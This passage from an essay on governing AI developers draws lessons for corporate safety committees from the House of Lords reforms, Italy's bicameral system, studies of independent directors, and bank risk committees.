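The rise after 2001 isn't convincing evidence on its own, because the old chamber had defeated Labour even more often in the 1970s. Russell acknowledged this and predicted that the real test would come under a Conservative government. From 2015 to 2024, Conservative governments lost almost five times as many votes a year as they had from 1979 to 1997, even though the chamber's formal powers were much the same.

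Other things had changed as well. The Lords defeated the government a record 128 times in the 2021–22 session. Anderson (2022), in *Examining last session's record-breaking number of government defeats*, attributes this to Boris Johnson's controversial program and his government's unwillingness to compromise where earlier governments probably would have. But a Conservative majority in the Lords would presumably have blocked fewer of his plans.

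Russell's evidence on how often the Lords gave way is harder to explain by party, because she compares two Labour governments. In the three years from October 1974, the Commons rejected more than 400 Lords amendments, and the Lords nearly always accepted the rejection. The Lords insisted on an amendment in only four bills during the whole 1974–79 parliament, compared with 17 in the 2001–05 parliament. Russell notes that Blair's large majority and the content of his bills may also have contributed to the increase.

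### Why the reformed chamber was stronger

The reform gave a smaller party, the Liberal Democrats, the deciding votes. Progressive Britain's *The contemporary House of Lords* (2013) attributes 419 of the chamber's 458 defeats of the Labour government to them. When they joined a coalition with the Conservatives in 2010, defeats fell to about 20 a year. The same members opposed the government much less effectively once their party was part of it. This is a reason to consider a safety committee's current ties to management as well as its members' careers.

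The chamber also has about 200 independent members, called crossbenchers, including many experts. They are perhaps the closest equivalent to outside directors. Russell found that they had much less influence on votes than the Liberal Democrats, because few of them turned up and they didn't vote together. Only 12 of the government's 283 defeats between 1999 and 2005 happened when the Liberal Democrats supported it. A safety committee of distinguished outsiders could have the same weakness if each member attends a few meetings and prepares alone.

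Members of the Lords also seem to have felt more entitled to use their powers after the reform. In Russell's 2007 survey, 76% of members said the reform had made the chamber more legitimate, and 86% said members had become more confident in demanding changes. Members have an interest in believing this, but 57% of members of the Commons also called the Lords more legitimate in a 2004 survey. Before the reform, the chamber differed from the Commons in a way that many people thought indefensible, so using its full powers would have invited an attack on its membership.

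Lijphart's scale doesn't capture legitimacy well. He deducted half a point from Britain's score because its upper chamber was a relic, but Mueller, Vatter and Dick (2021) object that he reduces legitimacy to how members get their seats and then mixes it with power. In *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013), Russell proposes treating legitimacy as a third dimension. For a safety committee, this could mean that executives and staff must consider its members qualified and fairly chosen. Management could easily dismiss objections from a committee of celebrities.

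### How many of the objections succeeded

The Commons can overturn a government defeat in the Lords, so the number of defeats is a poor measure of how often the Lords gets its way. Russell reports on 274 separate defeats between 1999 and 2006. The government accepted the Lords' position wholly or mostly in 40% of them, made very minor concessions in another 17%, and rejected it outright in 42%. The Lords was more likely to win on major policies than on minor ones.

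The years before the reform provide a rough comparison. Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, lists ten government defeats in the Lords on four bills about food safety, Scottish law, the health service and social security. The Commons reversed all ten, and the Lords gave way each time. Hansard (1998) lists 11 defeats on bills between March and November 1993, of which the Commons overturned eight. These samples are small and come from a period of Conservative government, but they suggest that the Lords won less often before the reform.

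*The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (Russell and Sciara, 2008) found that the government wasn't significantly more likely to give in when the Lords defeated it by a larger majority. Support outside the Lords seems to have mattered more. In 2008, the government wanted to hold terrorist suspects for up to 42 days without charge, and the Commons approved this by only nine votes. After the Lords rejected the plan, the government dropped it rather than risk another Commons vote. Outside members of a safety board may similarly have more influence when some of the company's own researchers openly share their concerns.

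Some of the Lords' influence doesn't appear in the voting record. After 1997, ministers had to write a plan for getting each bill through the Lords before they could introduce it. If they couldn't persuade colleagues that the Lords would pass a measure, they might not introduce it. A safety committee that rarely stops a release could therefore be effective if staff fix problems because they expect the committee to ask about them.

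But anticipating a review can also lead people to hold back concessions. Ministers sometimes refused a concession in the Commons so that they would have something to offer in the Lords. Similarly, a manager who expects the committee to demand one extra safeguard might leave an obvious one out of the plan and then agree to add it. The committee would believe it had made the release safer, even though the company had intended to include that safeguard all along.

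### Useful objections and obstruction

In January 2022, the Lords defeated the government 14 times in one day on a policing bill. Ministers had added new criminal offences after the bill had passed the Commons. Russell defended the Lords in an interview with PoliticsHome, saying that such late changes insulted the Commons as well. The Lords' review was useful because the Commons had never examined the new offences. A developer creates the same problem if it gives a model new tools after the safety tests are finished.

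The employment rights bill is a less clear case. The Labour government elected in 2024 wanted to protect workers against unfair dismissal from their first day in a job, but after resistance in the Lords it accepted that protection would start after six months. A Conservative article in PoliticsHome calls this a sensible compromise that protected business. Croft (2026), in *Can Starmer stop the Tory dinosaurs blocking the House of Lords?*, describes the Lords as obstructive. The government had to drop a large part of the bill or wait more than a year to override the Lords. Croft also reports that Conservatives split up groups of similar amendments at the last minute so that each would need its own debate.

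Both accounts are partisan, and their disagreement is partly about whether employers or workers should bear the risk. No later event could prove one side right, as an accident can prove that a safety committee missed a hazard. The Lords' record is therefore good evidence that composition affects how often a body objects and whether it persists in its objections, but poor evidence of how often those objections are correct.

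Parliament changed the chamber's membership again in March 2026, when it voted to remove the remaining hereditary peers, according to WKYU's *No Nobles Day* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords* explains that the government agreed to offer extra life peerages to the Conservatives and crossbenchers. Some of the same people will therefore keep their seats as life peers, which may make the effect of the change hard to measure.

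### Italy's two similar chambers

Italy's parliament has two chambers with equal powers. Both must pass a bill in identical wording, and a government needs the confidence of both. Their memberships are also similar, because voters elect nearly all the members of each, usually from the same parties. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety board whose members resemble management and which has a full veto over management's decisions.

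Two chambers with different majorities can deadlock under these rules. In 2013, Italy's center-left won a majority in the lower chamber but not in the Senate, because the electoral law gave extra seats to the national winner in the lower chamber and to regional winners in the Senate. Forming a government took about two months. When the same parties control both chambers, the chambers conflict less, but the second review may be less thorough. Italian critics complain of "alternating unicameralism", in which one chamber examines a bill and the other has time only to approve it.

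In 2016, Italian voters rejected a reform proposed by the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, that would have taken away most of the Senate's powers. Ezrow (2023), in *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, cites a survey in which more than 60% of voters said they had decided on the content of the reform, while fewer than 15% said they had voted to reward or punish Renzi's government. This suggests that many Italians objected to the reform itself, but it doesn't show that the Senate catches errors.

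A second chamber that can bring down a government also affects which parties join the government. Diermeier, Eraslan and Merlo (2007) estimated a model of how parties in parliamentary democracies form coalitions, and found that removing this power from second chambers would lead to smaller coalitions but wouldn't change how long governments last. Similarly, a body with power over a company's leadership, such as Anthropic's separately appointed trust, could influence which executives the company chooses without ever dismissing one.

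American state legislatures provide better evidence on when a second review is thorough. Brown and Garlick (2024), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, compared what happened to bills after the first chamber passed them. In legislatures with more time and resources, the second chamber was less likely to agree to the bills. Where members had less of both, the chambers divided the work and largely endorsed each other's bills.

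A lower rate of agreement could mean that the second body raises more false alarms, catches more real errors, or both. Still, the evidence suggests that a second body without staff will tend to approve what it receives, even if its rules give it a full veto.

### How a company differs from a parliament

Members of a second chamber usually hold secure seats. A senator answers to voters, and a life peer in Britain normally keeps her seat however she votes. By contrast, a company director may need the support of other directors to stay on the board, and an employee on a safety group needs her managers' support. If members who can be removed easily are less willing to object, a company would have to protect their positions before it could expect the effects Britain saw from a change in membership.

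Legislators can also read the whole bill. They may misunderstand it, but the government can't keep any clause secret, and outside lawyers can explain what it does. A safety committee can't understand a model by reading its code, and it may not know which tests the staff left out. Its members will therefore spend some of their time getting information that legislators receive automatically.

Public debate helps a second chamber too. A member of the Lords can appeal to newspapers, voters and rebels in the Commons, and the government loses public support when it ignores a popular objection. A safety committee mostly works in private, on material the company has good reasons to keep confidential. Its members can threaten to resign or to publish their disagreement, but they can't easily win public support for a concern about an unreleased model.

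Delay also has different consequences for a parliament and an AI developer. When the Lords delays a bill, the old law normally stays in force and no rival parliament passes the bill first, whereas competitors keep working on their own models while a safety committee holds one up. The Lords can delay most bills for up to a year, and an AI developer could lose its lead in that time. If a less careful competitor takes the lead, the delay might even make the public less safe.

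A parliament can repeal a bad law, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get back the copies people have downloaded. A committee therefore has a better reason to accept some false alarms when it reviews such a release than the Lords has when it delays a tax. A model that customers can use only through the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, so the committee could reasonably let it go ahead on weaker evidence.

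## Studies of independent company directors

Company boards resemble a safety committee more than parliaments do, because directors meet in private and learn about the company mostly from the executives they oversee. There are also thousands of boards to study. *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) shows that independent directors' share of board seats at large American public companies rose from about 20% in 1950 to about 75% in 2005.

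Researchers have asked whether independent directors raise profits, restrain executives' pay or keep the accounts accurate. These studies don't measure catastrophic harm to people outside the company. A director who talked management out of a profitable but dangerous product could make the company's results look worse. The studies are therefore more useful for learning when directors understand a company and stand up to its chief executive than for estimating how many hazards a safety committee would catch.

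### How a stock exchange defines independence

Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must normally have a majority of independent directors. A director is independent only if the board decides that she has no material relationship with the company. Some ties disqualify her whatever the board thinks. For example, she is not independent if, within the last three years, the company employed her, employed a close relative as an executive, or paid her more than $120,000 in any 12 months, not counting director's fees and certain pensions.

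Business ties can also disqualify a director from counting as independent, but the limit is high when her employer is large. She fails the test if her employer's yearly payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. If a bank with revenue of $15 billion buys services from an AI developer, the bank's chief executive could sit on the developer's board and pass this test as long as the payments stay within $300 million a year. The board would still have to decide whether the relationship was material, but that leaves the judgment to her fellow directors.

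Owning a lot of shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange requires independence from management, not from stockholders. This makes sense for a board that protects investors, but a safety committee would need a stricter rule. Friendship isn't on the list of disqualifying ties either, although a board can consider it.

The exchange has stricter rules for audit committees, which oversee the company's accounts. They must have at least three members, all independent. This applies even to companies where one person or group controls most of the votes for directors, although the exchange does not require these companies to have a mostly independent board. Lawmakers could treat safety committees at founder-controlled AI developers the same way.

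### Why simple comparisons mislead

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) found that large American companies with more independent boards didn't perform better over the long term. Bhagat and Black measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders. A ten-member board with seven independent directors, two executives and one former employee would score 50%.

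Bhagat and Black also found that unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, with no evidence that it helped. This makes simple comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose an independent board raises a company's profit margin by one point, but companies add independent directors only after their margins have fallen three points behind their competitors'. Companies with independent boards would then have margins two points lower than the others, and the directors would seem to have done harm.

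The error can also go the other way and make friendly boards look good, because a very successful chief executive may have enough influence to fill the board with friends. A comparison of AI developers would have the same problem. If companies appoint independent safety committees because their models are unusually dangerous or have already caused an accident, those companies could have more incidents than the rest.

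In *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) found that companies with more independent boards had worse operating performance before 2002 and better operating performance afterward. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, tightening the rules on accounting and boards after scandals at Enron and other companies. Perhaps trouble was less often the reason companies added independent directors once rules required them, but the act changed so much else that it's hard to be sure.

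### Checking accounts and dismissing chief executives

Profit depends on many things that directors barely influence, so a better test might be whether directors do a particular job well, such as preventing managers from manipulating earnings. A company can count a sale as income before the customer pays. Adjustments like this, called accruals, are a normal part of accounting, but managers can use them to make the results look better. If accruals add $30 million to a company's profit when its business would normally justify $20 million, the other $10 million is abnormal.

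Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, found that companies with more independent boards or audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals. When companies reduced either kind of independence, abnormal accruals rose sharply. Changes within the same companies are more convincing evidence than a comparison between different companies, but they don't prove that independence made the accounts more honest. Managers who planned to make the results look better than they were might have removed independent directors first.

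A rule that applies to all listed companies avoids some of this difficulty. From December 1999, American exchanges required fully independent audit committees. *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?* (Kim and Klein, 2017) compared how share prices reacted to the rule at companies it affected and at others, and found no evidence that it raised market values. This suggests that investors expected little benefit from making the last few committee members independent. It doesn't contradict Klein's earlier result, because a committee can make accounts more honest without making the company more valuable.

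Directors can also dismiss the chief executive. Weisbach (1988) found that chief executives were much more likely to leave after poor results when outsiders made up at least 60% of the board, but those companies had chosen their own boards. Guo and Masulis (2019) studied companies that the 2003 exchange rules required to make their boards or nominating committees more independent. Afterwards, these companies became more likely to force out a chief executive for poor performance. This is better evidence that independence was the cause, because the rules forced the change.

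Independence therefore seems to help more with checking management than with general performance. But a director does not need to understand a company's engineering to see that its profits have fallen for three years. A safety committee has to decide whether a model is dangerous before it has hurt anyone, using technical evidence held mostly by staff. The dismissals are good evidence that independent directors are more willing to act against a chief executive, but much weaker evidence that they would recognize a hazard.

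### When rules forced companies to add outsiders

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied whether independent directors are more effective at companies that outsiders find easy to understand. They used the rules on audit committees, and the later requirement that most of the board be independent, as a natural experiment. Companies that didn't already meet the rules had to find new directors, while the others didn't have to change their boards.

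Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), an early draft of the study, shows how much the rules changed boards. About 36% of the companies lacked a fully independent audit committee in 2000. Over the next five years, these companies increased the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points. The share of all the companies with mostly independent boards rose from 76% to 94%.

The researchers predicted how much each company's board would change, based on whether its audit committee had met the requirement in 2000. They then compared the predicted change with the change in the company's performance by 2005. Using the predicted change instead of the actual one excludes most directors whom companies added for their own reasons, such as a fall in profits.

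The researchers used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to measure how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company. A company is probably easier to learn about if many analysts follow it, and harder if their forecasts differ widely or turn out to be badly wrong. The researchers ranked companies on each of these three measures and averaged the ranks into an index from 0 to 1.

In their model, the effect of adding independent directors is:

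β + γC

C is the company's score on the index. β is the effect at a company that is very easy to understand, where C is 0, and γ is how much the effect changes as C rises from 0 to 1. If β is positive and γ is negative and large enough, independent directors help companies that are easy to understand and harm those that are hard to understand.

The researchers found this pattern. The table gives the published results, as Tung (2011) reports them in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, for a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of independent directors. On a ten-member board, this means replacing one insider with an independent director. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

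| Change in performance | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

These are large effects for one seat. The effect changes along a straight line, reaching zero 43% of the way from the easiest companies to the hardest for return on assets, 34% for Tobin's Q and 61% for stock returns. Companies near the middle gained or lost little, and a study that lumped all companies together would find almost no effect. This helps explain why earlier researchers had found so little. Duchin and colleagues also found no significant effect when they ignored information costs.

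Companies seem to have given these costs little weight when choosing their boards. By one estimate, the share of independent directors was just 2.7% lower at the companies hardest to understand. Tung suggests that managers at some transparent companies had kept outsiders off the board to avoid oversight, and that the rules then improved those companies. At opaque companies, a board of insiders may already have been the best choice for stockholders.

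The method depends on the assumption that missing the audit committee requirement affected later performance only through the board. This might be wrong, because Sarbanes-Oxley also changed accounting oversight and financial disclosure, and companies without independent audit committees may have had to make other expensive changes. The study also begins in 2000, when technology shares were crashing, so companies whose earnings were hard to forecast could have suffered for reasons unrelated to their directors.

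Tung raises another difficulty, that a company's transparency can change. Indian companies improved their accounts when foreign banks entered their markets, apparently to get better terms on loans. A company might similarly disclose more after independent directors join and ask for it. This is encouraging for anyone designing a safety committee, because it means information can become easier to obtain.

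### Companies that changed only the labels

The rules created a second natural experiment. Some companies complied without replacing anyone, because directors who had previously counted as insiders or affiliates met the new definition of independence. Others had to bring in new directors. Donald Bowen, a finance researcher, compared the two groups and summarized the results in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

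The companies that had only relabeled their directors did significantly better and devoted a 28.3% larger share of their investment to research and acquisitions than the companies that changed their boards. Bowen argues that chance effectively determined which companies could relabel, so the new directors must have caused the difference. His explanation is that the departing directors knew things about the company that their replacements didn't, and that risky research is especially hard to evaluate without such knowledge.

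This result is less favorable to independence than Duchin and colleagues' average of roughly zero, but both studies suggest that knowledge of the company matters a lot. Some of the loss may have been temporary, since new directors need time to learn. Whether the result is bad also depends on what one wants from a board. Stockholders lose when a company abandons promising research, but the public could gain if the research would have produced something dangerous, and one cannot tell from performance or total investment whether it would have.

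A formal test of independence may change little. Bowen's relabeled directors had the same relationship with the chief executive the day after they became independent as the day before. An AI developer could likewise write its own definition of independence to fit the people already on its safety committee, and the White House accord would apparently allow this.

### What costly information implies for AI developers

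An unreleased AI model is about as hard for outsiders to understand as anything a company makes. If the results on company boards carry over, adding independent directors to a developer's safety committee could make its decisions worse. That prediction matches Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards and Harris and Raviv's model of who should decide. But Duchin and colleagues can't tell whether outsiders did badly because managers withheld information or because the outsiders couldn't interpret what they received.

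Another limitation is that the study's index measures how hard a company's finances are for outsiders to understand, rather than how hard its safety risks are to judge. Dozens of analysts may forecast a large technology company's profits accurately, so it would count as easy to understand even if no outsider could tell whether its next model would help someone make a biological weapon. A small software company with erratic earnings would count as opaque even if its product were harmless. The study therefore supports a general point about uninformed overseers, but it can't show how hard a particular AI developer would be for outsiders to understand.

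The study also measures only stockholders' losses, while the public bears much of the harm from a missed hazard. Independent members could therefore be worth having even if they lower profits, provided they stop some dangerous releases.

The most useful lesson is probably to make information easier for the committee to get before, or at least while, making it more independent. In the formula β + γC, a company can't easily change γ, but it can reduce C, for example by giving the committee its own testers.

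Duchin and colleagues also checked whether their results came from directors' expertise rather than their independence. The effect remained after they accounted for financial expertise, academic posts and executive or consulting jobs at other companies. None of these backgrounds had a significant effect of its own. But a professor of history and a professor of machine learning would both count as academics, so this doesn't show that technical knowledge would be useless on an AI safety committee.

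### Friends who pass the test

A director can be formally independent and still find it hard to oppose the chief executive. In 2003, a Delaware court considered a special committee that the software company Oracle had set up to decide how to handle a stockholder lawsuit against some of its directors. The committee's two members were Stanford professors. One defendant was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of them. A second had directed millions of dollars in donations to Stanford, and a third was Oracle's chief executive, who had given the university millions and was considering giving more.

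The judge doubted that the two professors could be impartial and refused their request to dismiss the case. According to Tung, the professors could still have qualified as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, which require companies to disclose some large donations but don't automatically disqualify directors because of them.

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for weaker ties. As Tung describes the study, they examined the boards of the largest American companies, the Fortune 100, from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each independent director shared a university, military service, region of birth, academic discipline or industry with the chief executive. A shared university counted only if the two were born within three years of each other, so that they had probably been students at the same time. They called a director with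 at least two of these ties "socially dependent".

A majority of formally independent directors made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. But where most directors were both formally and socially independent, the chief executive earned $3.3 million a year less, about a quarter of the $12.8 million average. Among companies with formally independent audit committees, chief executives received bonuses about $734,000 larger if at least one committee member was socially dependent, compared with an average bonus of $2.6 million.

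Socially dependent boards also protected chief executives when the company did badly. After a 20% fall in the share price, the chief executive's total pay fell by 10.2% less under such a board. The chief executive was also 3.7% less likely to lose the job, with other factors equal.

Hwang and Kim estimated how much extra pay chief executives received from having a socially dependent board. Companies with more of this extra pay performed worse over the following years, which suggests that their directors were weak monitors and not just good advisers. This is evidence against a more favorable explanation, that complicated companies need directors who get along with the chief executive and could be paying him more because his job is harder. Tung objects that the study didn't account for some other sources of influence, such as whether the chief executive took office before the directors who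 set his pay.

These findings create a problem for AI safety committees, because two of the five ties are also signs of expertise. An AI researcher who joins the board of a company run by another AI researcher probably shares his academic discipline and certainly shares his industry. She would count as socially dependent even if they had never met. A rule that excluded everyone with two such ties would remove many of the people best able to read a safety evaluation. A more sensible rule would accept shared training and be stricter about ties that add no knowledge, such as an old friendship or a donation to the member's university.

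Tung doubts that any rule could list every relationship that matters. He thinks it may be better to rely on judges, who can examine the details of a case afterwards, as the Oracle judge did. A later correction is often good enough for a decision about executives' pay, but a safety decision may be impossible to correct. Someone outside the company would therefore need to examine members' ties before they join the committee.

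### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Some directors owe their seats to the chief executive but have nothing else in common with him. Researchers measure this possibility by co-option, the share of the board appointed after he took office. If six of ten directors joined after him, co-option is 60%, even if all six are formally independent. The idea is that he probably had some say in choosing them, and they may feel they owe him something.

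John Core, Robert Holthausen and David Larcker found in 1999 that chief executives earned more when a larger share of the outside directors had joined after them. Tung also cites studies that found higher pay when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, and when he had been appointed before the head of the pay committee joined the board. These findings are consistent with directors returning a favor. But chief executives who perform well may earn more for that reason, and they also tend to stay longer, so more of their directors will have joined after them.

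Hwang and Kim's findings agree with these older studies that passing a formal test isn't enough to make a director independent. Bowen adds on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that companies can deliberately choose directors who are independent on paper but supportive of executives, citing a 2014 study by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen.

Co-option is a poor measure at a company whose founder still runs it, because every director who joined after the founding would count as co-opted, even one the founder had opposed. Anthropic's trust appointed most of the company's directors, so they depend less on Dario Amodei than the measure would suggest. Paul Christiano would also count as co-opted at OpenAI, despite his public criticism of the industry. It is more informative to ask who proposed a member, who could have blocked her appointment and who can remove her.

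Resignations can increase co-option too. *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) describes research by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz on whether outside directors quit when a company needs them most. They concluded that this drawback of independence was economically significant. An outsider usually has another career and a reputation to protect, so leaving is easier for her than for an executive. If a member of a safety committee resigns over a dangerous release, her departure may alert the public, but it also removes a vote against the release and opens a seat. A chief executive who influences appointments could help fill that seat with someone more agreeable.

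## Studies of expertise, pay and risk committees

Large banks employ people to restrain profitable risks, so they resemble AI developers more than most companies do. A trader's bonus may depend on this year's profits, while the loss from a bad bet can come years later and fall partly on depositors or taxpayers. The chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risks across the whole bank, leads a staff that resembles a management safety group. The board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee how the bank manages those risks, resembles a board safety committee.

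After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee by July 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists the main requirements for a risk committee. The committee must be separate from the board's other committees and meet at least once a quarter. Its chair must be independent, all its members must understand risk management, and at least one must be an expert with experience in it. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the committee.

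Like OpenAI's memorandum with California, the rule focuses more on the chair's independence than on the other members'. It requires more expertise than the memorandum does, but outsiders can't easily check whether members have it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues wanted to record which banks complied, but could not judge objectively from directors' biographies whether all of them understood risk management. A law requiring AI expertise on safety committees would have the same problem unless someone, perhaps a regulator, questioned the members.

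### An index of risk management strength

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether banks with powerful risk officers and active risk committees took fewer dangerous risks. They covered 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. They collected six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009, mostly from its public filings.

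| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| The officer ranks as an executive | 40.2% |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
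| The committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% |

The researchers combined these facts into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to facts that tend to go together. They therefore didn't have to decide how much a high salary should count relative to frequent meetings.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would reduce the average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%. The difference was about 5% in a comparison that didn't adjust for each bank's permanent characteristics.

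Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Outside those years, a higher index wasn't associated with better stock returns. A bank's owners may therefore see little benefit from a strong risk officer until something goes wrong, and the same is probably true of a safety body at an AI developer.

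But cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and take fewer risks, without the officers making much difference. The researchers found some evidence of this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. They seem to have kept the same attitude to risk after the crisis.

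To separate the officers' influence from the bank's attitude to risk, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own attitude shouldn't have much effect on what its peers did. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that attitude explains everything. Ellul and Yerramilli still think both explanations matter and are very difficult to tell apart.

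It is also unclear what the risk officers prevented. Banks with a higher index held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but the difference was no longer significant once the study accounted for the largest banks' disproportionate holdings. The lower share of bad loans is better evidence that someone had been refusing business, though the study doesn't show who.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

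A risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to persuade him to give up profits that his pay depends on. If the chief executive refuses, the directors may never hear of the disagreement. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether the reporting line made a difference in a sample of 372 American banks.

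One study compared banks' risk-governance arrangements in 2006 with their stock returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other measures of risk governance made no significant difference, including, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, whether the bank had a risk committee.

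One reason may be that many committees did little before the crisis. Aebi and colleagues cite a survey of 20 large banks by Mongiardino and Plath. Most of the banks had a risk committee in 2007, but most of those committees rarely met and had too few independent members with financial knowledge. Most also had a chief risk officer, but the officer had too little access to the board and too little influence over the chief executive.

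The result on reporting lines gives some support to Schuett's proposal that an AI developer's internal auditors report to the board. But it comes from a single crisis, and boards that already worried about risk may have been more likely to ask for direct reports. Changing the reporting line may therefore not bring the same benefit if the directors remain uninterested in risk.

Aebi and colleagues also point out that a strong risk officer can be unpopular in good years. Before the crisis, banks were earning returns on equity of around 30%, and a bank that took less risk would have looked worse than its competitors. A safety team that delays a model while rival developers release theirs is in a similar position, and there might never be a crisis that shows the team was right.

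### Financially expert directors before the crisis

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks took more risk before the 2008 crisis when more of their independent directors were financial experts. These banks did slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The results cast some doubt on the view, which many people held after 2008, that banks had needed directors who understood finance.

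In an early draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) reported the opposite pattern for independence. Financial companies with a higher percentage of independent directors had lower risk, as measured from market prices. Expertise and independence could therefore have opposite effects on risk when combined on the same board, so a rule that requires both may not get the sum of their benefits.

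A related study by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz covered 98 banks in several countries. According to Aebi and colleagues, it found that banks whose boards scored higher on a commercial rating of how well they served stockholders performed worse in the crisis. These boards differ from the friendly board in Adams and Ferreira's model, which is lenient with the chief executive. A board that serves stockholders can be tough on the chief executive and still want him to take more risk.

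The simplest reading of these studies is that expertise makes directors better at whatever their incentives and duties point them towards. Bank directors mostly served stockholders, who can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of stockholders' money and $95 billion of deposits, and can make a bet equally likely to gain $10 billion or lose $15 billion. The bet loses $2.5 billion on average, but stockholders gain $2.5 billion on average because they can't lose more than their $5 billion. If the bet fails, depositors, or the government that insures them, bear the other $10 billion of the loss.

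A director who didn't understand this bet might refuse it out of caution, while an expert would see that it was good for stockholders and could approve it, sincerely believing she was doing her job. An AI developer's stockholders are in a similar position, because their shares can't fall below zero however much harm a model does to people outside the company. If this reading is right, putting an expert machine learning researcher with the same incentives as management on a safety committee could make matters worse.

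### Other explanations for the experts' poor record

Minton and colleagues concluded that their results weren't explained by powerful chief executives choosing experts who would agree with them. The directors seem to have supported the extra risk themselves.

Experts may also be overconfident. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) covers 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk without performing better. The researchers suggest that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Customers own a cooperative bank, and its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so pressure to raise the share price can't explain this result. Overconfidence would be harder for a safety committee to fix than a bad incentive,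 which it can address by refusing to pay its members in shares.

Bankers on the board may also have shared the bank's blind spots. They had learned the trade when house prices mostly rose, and they may have trusted the same forecasts as the executives they oversaw. If so, their review would have repeated the executives' own. A safety committee of former AI developers might likewise share the industry's assumptions about which tests matter, even if none of them owned any shares.

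The causation could also run the other way. A bank that planned to expand into complicated securities had good reason to recruit directors who understood them, and it would have taken more risk whoever joined. Banks with expert directors may also have seen less need for strong controls. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more financially experienced independent directors scored lower on their index of risk management, and they interpret the two as substitutes. Some of the harm that seems to come from expert directors might therefore come from a shortage of risk staff.

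Another difficulty is that worse stock returns don't necessarily mean a company was more likely to fail. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Erkens and others of 296 financial companies in 30 countries, in which companies with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. This was partly because they raised more capital from investors, which moved wealth from existing stockholders to creditors. Raising that capital probably also made the companies less likely to fail.

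Researchers disagree about how board independence related to bank performance in the crisis. Cornett and others, in a study of about 300 American banks that Aebi and colleagues also cite, found that banks with more independent boards did better.

### Experts whose job is to watch risk

Expertise seems to have worked better on risk committees than on boards in general. Ellul and Yerramilli split their index into parts, including the quality of the risk committee, which they measured by whether an independent member had worked in finance and whether the committee met often. Committee quality mattered most for tail risk, bad loans and stock returns in the crisis, while the risk officer's relative pay mattered more for profits. But neither had a significant effect on tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over a longer period, so it's hard to say how much the expertise contributed.

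In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast. At banks that had set up a risk committee voluntarily, more expertise on the committee went with fewer bad loans and better returns for the amount of risk. Bad loans averaged half a percent of a bank's assets, and the share was a quarter of a percentage point lower where half of the committee's members were experts than where none were. The study defined expertise loosely, counting anyone with an MBA as an expert.

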